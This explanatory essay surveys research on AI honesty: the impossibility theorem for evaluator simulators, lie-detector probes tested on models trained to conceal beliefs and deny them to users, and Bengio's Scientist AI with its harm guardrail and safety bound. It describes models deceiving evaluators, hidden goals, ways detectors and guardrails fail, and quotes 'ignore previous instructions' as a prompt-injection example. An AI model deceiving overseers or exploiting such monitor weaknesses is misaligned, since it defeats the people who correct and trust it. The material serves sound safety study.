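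Friedl and colleagues prove that an AI's honest answers are also truthful if its observations determine the correct answer and it is capable enough to use them. Here, a fully capable AI is one that would earn the highest possible expected reward under any change in its environment. For example, if the weather AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

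The proof uses an earlier result that an AI close to this standard must have learned an accurate model of its environment. If the observations determine the answer, a perfect model assigns the correct answer a probability of 1. Once the AI's model is close enough to perfect to assign the correct answer a probability above one half, the AI's best guess is correct, because every other answer is less likely.

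This result applies to almost all environments in which the AI's answer affects nothing except its own reward, provided the best way to answer depends on the environment. It does not cover performative predictions such as the bank-run forecast, because those answers affect more than the reward.

### When rewarding truth is enough

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even if the AI is sometimes wrong. Suppose a referee has linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and an infallible video review checks all his decisions. If he earns 1 point for each correct decision, he averages 0.99 by following the linesmen and 0.01 by contradicting them, so he does best to report what he believes.

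Random errors in the review need not change this. If the review gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, following the linesmen still earns 0.892 on average, compared with 0.108 for contradicting them.

Predictable errors are more dangerous. If the review always allows the home team's goals, a capable referee will learn to allow them too, even when he believes the scorer was offside. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluator simulator. Developers therefore need to leave questions that the evaluators would predictably get wrong out of training, but the impossibility theorem shows that this isn't enough.

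### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards the AI for giving the answer that the evaluator considers most likely. Developers train the AI in some, but not all, of the possible variations of its environment. Suppose that:

- the evaluator never makes a mistake in the training variations
- the evaluator does make a mistake in at least one other variation
- the training strategy is indifferent between all AIs that perform optimally in the training variations, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

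Then the training strategy may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two goals:

1. One goal is to give the answer that is most likely to be true. The other is to give the answer that the evaluator will judge to be true.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. An AI that always pursues the evaluator's approval therefore performs optimally in training, and an indifferent training strategy may produce it.
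4. Outside training, the evaluator gets some question wrong, and this AI gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

For example, suppose an engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes. An honest AI and an evaluator simulator could both match every label. Developers then show them a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest AI says the program is incorrect, and the simulator says it is correct.

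Friedl and colleagues also summarise the theorem more broadly: if feedback depends only on an AI's behaviour, training can't guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is never wrong. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the training strategy is indifferent. If developers can't rule out any AI that performs perfectly in training, they can't rule out a dishonest one. The theorem still usefully shows that more careful labelling can't solve the problem by itself, because even flawless training labels don't reveal what an AI will do when the evaluators are wrong.

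A proper scoring rule doesn't avoid this difficulty. It gives a forecaster who wants the reward a reason to be honest, but developers need an AI that stays honest after training, when there may be no reward. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, including Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose as a partial answer to the problem.

### No guarantee of honesty is not proof of dishonesty

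According to the theorem, training may produce an evaluator simulator, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. An AI can be honest even if its developers have no proof of it.

Real training methods also find some solutions more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the vault, and translating that into answers may be easier than working out what a person would think. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translation could be harder than imitating human judgement. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If the AI's model contained nothing that corresponded to a diamond, it would be unclear what would count as an honest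 answer about one.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the evaluators would be right in every possible situation. That is unrealistic for most questions, but better instruments can let evaluators check more answers. For example, astronomers first inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope.

### Training that favours the honest reporter

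Developers could try to make training prefer an honest reporter to a simulator with the same score. The Alignment Research Center, which presented the problem in 2021, held a contest for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

One idea was to reward a reporter for giving different answers when the predictor's internal state changes. An honest reporter distinguishes a safe diamond from a hacked camera, while a simulator gives the same answer if the footage is the same. However, a simulator could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person might consider possible, then describing it.

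Another proposal would penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until the tenth, when it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth because a person could no longer see the screen going up.

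This works only if small changes in the world correspond to small changes inside the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning. The penalty could then apply mainly to the honest reporter.

Other entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task. But the reporter could pass information to that AI through its choice of words, just as an oracle could hide a message in its choice among valid proofs.

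The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so it tested each proposal by looking for a possible system that would defeat it. The counterexamples it found rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that the methods would fail on the systems people build.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers tell the model during training how good the evaluation is, and users later ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This could help if the model learns how answers should improve as evaluators become better informed. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so developers still have to trust the model to extrapolate correctly.

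### Looking for beliefs inside the system

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to use these activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually recover the correct answer from the activations, even when the model's own answer was wrong.

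More recent tests show that such methods can be fragile. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, first tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie. They then trained 13 models to hide a belief. One of these models reasoned that its user was female and chose feminine French word endings for her, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it accepts. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures for prompted lies come from the models that the researchers later trained to lie.

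| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer (Apollo) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI that read the models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This favored the method, since a model that concealed its reasoning would be harder to catch.

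Some of the loss in accuracy came from the thresholds used to separate lies from honest answers. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the trained lies, the Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still helped distinguish lies from honest answers even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance.

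The original 2025 study reported that this probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies. If an oracle gave 100,000 answers and 100 were lies, at those rates the probe would catch about 73 lies and raise about 999 false alarms. The probe could help people decide which answers to investigate, but it couldn't certify that an answer was honest.

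Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested whether probes could still tell true answers from false ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, when true and false answers followed the same role-play instructions, earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.325 and 0.901, while a new probe reached 0.976.

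Von Klinski and colleagues also investigated why the earlier probes failed. In one test, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on questions like this, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, and the remaining probe failed another test completely.

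The researchers trained the new probe partly on questions where the instructions required a false answer, so that it couldn't rely on obedience as a sign of truth. Its AUROC stayed at 0.9 or above on all three models they tested, none larger than 70 billion parameters. There may be other misleading signals that they didn't find. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe was almost perfect on all three diagnostic tests but scored only 0.171 when the model played characters.

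Some researchers train one language model to read another's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They call this reader an activation oracle, although it isn't a confined AI. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), such a reader revealed a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training the reader further on such a model's activations can leave it unable to report particular concepts, so its failure to report a belief is weak evidence that the belief is absent.

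Writing the beginning of a model's reply and letting the model continue can uncover hidden knowledge more effectively than looking inside the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it, and the best methods for uncovering it worked this way.

Developers could also use a lie detector during training and penalise answers that it flags. This feedback depends on more than the model's behaviour, so the broad version of the impossibility claim doesn't cover it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detection scores of 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. These figures combine prompted and spontaneous lies, and the scores for the two kinds differed widely. Training against a detector could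 also teach a model to evade it, which Cooney and colleagues did not test.

Cooney's and von Klinski's teams tested lie detectors on answers that people already knew or beliefs that researchers had deliberately given the models. Like the reporter in the vault, a probe trained on facts that people know could learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true. To test for this, developers could train a probe with labels from people who had seen footage from only one camera, then check its answers with a second camera. If the probe detected thefts that only the second camera had recorded, it couldn't just be repeating what those people would believe. It might still be wrong about a theft that neither camera recorded.

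## A predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes: Scientist AI

Lie detectors look for dishonesty in an AI after it is trained. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to train an AI that never acquires a reason to be dishonest. He and his colleagues proposed this system, called Scientist AI, in 2025, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero announced in July 2026, gives a mathematical argument that such a system is very unlikely to become dangerous.

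Most oracle designs start with a capable AI that may already have goals, then confine it or remove its incentive to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues focus more on where those goals come from. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which often shows people protecting themselves and deceiving one another. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators like. Either stage could give a model goals that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit agency.

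Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, compare the system they want with the laws of physics, which describe how an apple falls without favouring any outcome. They think an AI is dangerous when it combines intelligence with many available actions and preferences about what happens. LawZero is trying to build an AI that is highly intelligent but has few available actions and no preferences.

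### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose an engineer's report contains the sentence "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes." An ordinary language model would learn to predict those words. Scientist AI would instead learn from a rewritten version:

An engineer wrote in an inspection report on 4 March 2025: "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes."

Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualisation. The new sentence is true even if the bridge is weak, because the engineer did write those words. The researchers call such a record a communication act, and reserve the plain factual form for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. If sensors showed the bridge bending by 12 millimetres under a test load, that measurement would enter the data as a fact.

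Whether the bridge can really carry 40 tonnes is now a latent variable. A neural network called the predictor, or Q, estimates its probability. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior belief on all the data. For a statement y, a context x, data D and a prior P₀, the target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The prior favours simple accounts of how the world works.

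How much a claim counts as evidence depends on its source. Suppose a report says a bridge is strong enough, and before reading it we put the chance of that at 50 per cent. An independent engineer would write this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so the engineer's report raises the probability to 90 per cent. A company trying to sell the bridge might write it with probability 0.9 either way, so its report leaves the probability at 50 per cent. A thousand brochures repeating the claim wouldn't change the probability either if the company would have printed them whether or not the claim was true.

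Q can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help. For the bridge, it might propose "The steel has corroded." Suppose Q gives this a probability of 0.2, and puts the probability that the bridge is strong enough at 0.4 if the steel has corroded and 0.95 if it hasn't. The combined estimate is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.84.

Whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. Q therefore has to estimate whether the bridge can carry 40 tonnes even if nobody has tested it. Without this rule, Q would get little training on factual statements about history, psychology or politics, where almost all the data are things people have said.

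Users can ask Q about the bridge itself or what an engineer would say about it. To answer the second question, Q has to imitate a person, as a language model does, so an honest answer could still be a false statement about the bridge.

### Honesty as closeness to the evidence

Bengio and colleagues require honest answers to be calibrated and non-strategic, and they use the Bayesian posterior as the standard, so an honest answer is one that the prior and the data support. If they support a 90 per cent chance that a bridge will hold, 90 per cent is an honest answer even if the bridge collapses.

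They are particularly concerned about confident errors. For example, they might count it as a failure if Q gives a statement a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior gives it less than 90, or below 5 per cent when the posterior gives it more than 10. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues. However, the proof assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, which is difficult to achieve and already implies that large errors become rare.

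This standard also allows the system to withhold knowledge. If calculations inside the network showed that the bridge would fail, but Q answered 50 per cent, Q would not have made a confident false claim. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts this possibility but argues that with enough data and computation people could trust the system's confident answers. That may be enough for a safety check, since operators can refuse any action the system isn't confident is safe. It is less satisfactory for a scientist who wants to know everything the system has worked out.

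### Training without feedback from its own answers

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises or ranks a predictor for the actual, expected or desired effects of people using its predictions.

The rule also covers how developers choose between saved versions of a predictor. Suppose two versions fit the training data equally well, but one makes smaller errors after release because its forecasts push events towards predictable outcomes. Developers may not use those smaller errors as a reason to keep that version, because that would select for predictors that steer events. Oesterheld and colleagues warned about the same danger when developers try many training set-ups and keep the one with the highest score.

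Developers can still learn from what happens after release. If the system forecasts a bank run and one follows, they can add the forecast and the bank run to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. This doesn't reward the existing predictor, because it was trained on a fixed dataset. But if over the years developers kept whichever training method had produced the predictors with the most welcome effects, they would be selecting for consequences, even though each training run used a fixed dataset.

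The predictor still has to understand the effects of its answers. During training, it answers questions such as "What would be the probability of a bank run if the system published 30 per cent?" Bengio and colleagues write these as

Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" means that someone sets the published number to q. Publishing a forecast can change the future but tells Q nothing new about the past. Developers also block any training signal from passing back through the published number, so Q learns what each forecast would cause without being rewarded for choosing one of them.

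Fornasiere and colleagues borrow this use of counterfactual questions from the paper that proposed the counterfactual oracle, and say evaluating the answers accurately is still an open problem. A new system has no record of how people react to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. It isn't clear how well lessons from toy situations would apply to a national banking system.

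### A mathematical test for steering

A rule about developers' intentions is hard to check, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. The training process is consequence-invariant if it treats predictors the same way under any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged.

In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the system publishes the probability of a step to the right. If the published figure is between 25 and 75 per cent, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so checking accuracy can't reveal whether the system is steering the counter.

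If left and right are swapped everywhere and the predictor is itself consequence-invariant, a forecast of 70 per cent at +3 requires a forecast of 30 per cent at −3. The system therefore can't steer the counter to +5, because it would have to favour steps to the right at both positions, which both lie to the left of +5.

The predictor could still steer the counter towards 0 by forecasting 30 per cent at +3 and 70 per cent at −3. The symmetry does not prevent this because 0 is its own mirror image. It protects only against steering towards an outcome that has an equally likely counterpart. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical limitation and leave its analysis to future work. It seems serious, since few outcomes that people care about have such a counterpart.

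They prove that the Bayesian posterior passes this test. A partly trained predictor will almost certainly fail it because its errors will be lopsided, so they require only that the training process pass.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what readers see. Programmers write its rules openly and can audit them. When a forecast might affect its own outcome, the scaffold looks for a fixed point:

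q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

In the newspaper example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all satisfy this equation. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the scaffold can choose 10 per cent. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses Q as a guardrail to estimate the probability of a harmful event H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by a threshold α or more compared with withholding it.

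This helps when the only accurate forecast is harmful. In an earlier example, publishing the only fixed point raised a bank's chance of failure from 20 to 80 per cent, an increase of about 2.77 in log-odds. If α is 0.5, the scaffold publishes nothing, which seemed the best choice for depositors.

The guardrail can also block honest answers that would be dangerous to act on. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance at 55 per cent but estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure will cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

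The threshold is hard to choose because log-odds measure relative changes. With α at 0.5, the scaffold could let a risk rise from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds, they all pass the check, but together they could raise a risk from one in a million to about 2 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the increase over the whole period of use. Designers have to show that the checks on individual answers keep the total increase below this limit. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong if a hospital needs the answer in an emergency.

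### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on Q's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could underestimate the harm and let its own answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. Their main theorem says that at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

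The definitions of R_shell and C_bad group predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band.

The bands matter because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, so training must greatly change the overall mixture. The theorem is about whether training favours dangerous predictors over others equally close to the posterior.

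The table gives an invented example in which C_bad is 100.

| Loss band | Chance that the predictor is in this band | Dangerous before training | Largest possible share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Middle | 30% | 5 in a billion | 500 in a billion |
| Low | 60% | 2 in a billion | 200 in a billion |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each band gives 10 + 150 + 120 = 280 in a billion. The theorem gives a simpler and slightly looser limit by using the worst band's figure for every band, which gives 100 × 5 = 500 in a billion. The proof is essentially this calculation. If C_bad were 200 million instead, the limit would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

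The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how small the two numbers are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. The table shows what supports each part of the argument.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, provided C_bad is finite |
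| R_shell is tiny | Informal argument, with a calculation for an idealised case |
| C_bad is small enough | Informal argument |
| Training brings Q close to the posterior | Assumption |
| The posterior, used with the guardrail, stays within A_safe | Assumption that designers must check |

If the last assumption failed, a perfectly trained predictor would itself be dangerous.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

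Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that would make them all is

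0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They offer this figure only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure depends heavily on it. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single flaw, such as treating every flattering reply as harmless, that causes all 10,000 mistakes. The dangerous fraction is then at least one in a million, which is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They answer that a broad flaw makes a predictor less accurate and so moves it to a band with a higher loss. Within a band, only a few of the possible patterns of error would support the same harmful plan. A flaw that affects many training questions would plausibly raise the loss in this way, but one that affects only rare questions would hardly change it. They therefore require that questions about safety receive a minimum share of the weight in training.

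A geometric calculation shows why they expect the dangerous fraction to be small. If the errors of predictors in a band point in random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and only 10 dimensions matter for a particular harm, then on average 1 per cent of a predictor's squared error lies in those 10. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 10 per cent, their formula puts the dangerous fraction below about 4 × 10⁻³².

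Real networks don't make errors in random directions. If training barely penalises errors in the dimensions that matter, many predictors could have large errors there, and the fraction of dangerous predictors could be much higher. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Goals that arise by accident

Training could increase the dangerous fraction even if it never rewards harm. It might produce a network with its own goal, because the machinery for pursuing goals also helps with prediction. Such a network could answer the training questions well while waiting for an opportunity to manipulate people.

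Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter. To do serious harm, the network would still have to make a rare pattern of errors, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward it for finding that pattern. Training could favour the pattern only if it happened to correlate with something training does respond to. C_bad measures how much training could favour the pattern in this way.

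In Bengio's example from the game of Go, if about one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. Programs still learn to win at Go because training rewards winning. A behaviour's rarity among random networks therefore offers little protection if training favours that behaviour, so removing an explicit reward for harm is a real advantage.

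The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether some other pressure could push in the same direction. A hidden goal is a particular concern because it can coordinate thousands of errors at once, as the flattery flaw did. The reply leaves the objection as an open question about the size of C_bad.

Bengio and colleagues propose comparing predictors with equal losses to see whether signals available during training, such as gradients, identify the dangerous ones. If these signals do, training might concentrate on those predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues also suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

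The paper's introduction on LawZero's website says that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, whereas the version dated 14 July says that it "is given no stake". The second phrase is more accurate, because a system might acquire a goal that its developers didn't give it.

### Beliefs that can't be put into words

Scientist AI expresses its latent variables as sentences, so people can ask about them. But the network may represent things that no sentence captures, or give a sentence an unexpected meaning. For example, "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes" might mean "A well-informed engineer would say that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes." This would be another form of the evaluator simulator, and Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility theorem applies to this design too.

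Bengio and colleagues answer that a sentence has to keep the same meaning across many uses. The statement about the bridge must fit the load tests, the laws of mechanics, translations of the report and any claims that contradict it. They expect the ordinary meaning to explain all this more simply than a hidden one. That seems persuasive for bridges, which people can measure, but less so for a person's secret intentions, where almost all the data come from what people say.

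They accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution. If hidden reasoning affects the explanations, people can inspect those explanations. If it affects only the answers, it has to produce the coordinated errors that the safety bound covers. This again depends on R_shell and C_bad being small. When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meanings of latent variables would drift.

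Developers could test for some kinds of drift by checking that Q gives the same probability to paraphrases and translations of a statement, and that it distinguishes "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes" from "An engineer wrote that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes." Passing these tests would be encouraging, but Q could give consistent answers and still be wrong about matters that nobody can check.

### Unfinished rules for rewriting the data

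The design depends on separating facts from claims across a vast amount of text. Bengio and colleagues describe what this process must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm. Their main safeguard is to treat anything doubtful as a communication act, so that a false claim enters the data as a true record that someone made it. If rewriting the text this way introduces errors, they recommend checking the data and having the system withhold answers more readily.

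The boundary between factual statements and communication acts can still be hard to draw. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but people infer this from many studies, and under the paper's rule, a scientific article reporting it would be a communication act. Someone has to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough to put it in the factual form, and putting a false claim in that form would train Q to treat it as settled.

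As a side effect, the separation gives some protection against prompt injection. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that someone wrote them rather than treating them as a command. An attacker could still forge a source or corrupt the program that does the rewriting, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim to rule out such attacks.

### What the safety case leaves out

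The safety case covers harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, honest mistakes, data chosen to steer the posterior, and systems in which several predictors interact.

The theorem defines danger in terms of the posterior, so it can miss hazards that the data don't reveal. For example, the posterior may assign a low risk to a new chemical that nobody has studied. A predictor that matched the posterior would then count as safe even if its advice poisoned people. Finding the mistake would take experiments, because matching the posterior more closely would only reproduce it.

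The safety case also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, although they are easy to build. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Rob Wiblin objected that someone could ask the oracle how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal, then take the most promising one. Bengio replied that he planned to build a safe agent in much this way.

An agent might find plans that the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and an agent searches through 10,000 harmful plans, about 10 will get through. Bengio agreed that no guardrail would be perfect against a determined opponent. He proposes using one neural network as both agent and guardrail, and training it not to exploit questions on which its harm estimates are unreliable. This would need its own safety case, and it wouldn't help with an agent that another company had trained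 separately.

### From theory to a working system

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems as well as a tool for research. A guardrail has to recognise harmful plans made by the system it is checking, and Wiblin pointed out that a larger model might outwit it. Bengio accepted this but thought a guardrail could work with less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. A full agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford by itself.

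The paper reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is building the system in stages and testing each component at increasing scales. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would probably not meet all the conditions of the mathematical argument. For example, the paper calls for a predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model, but LawZero may fine-tune one to show improvements in honesty on a small scale. Such a version could show whether separating claims from facts makes answers more honest, but it might keep goals the original model learned from human writing.
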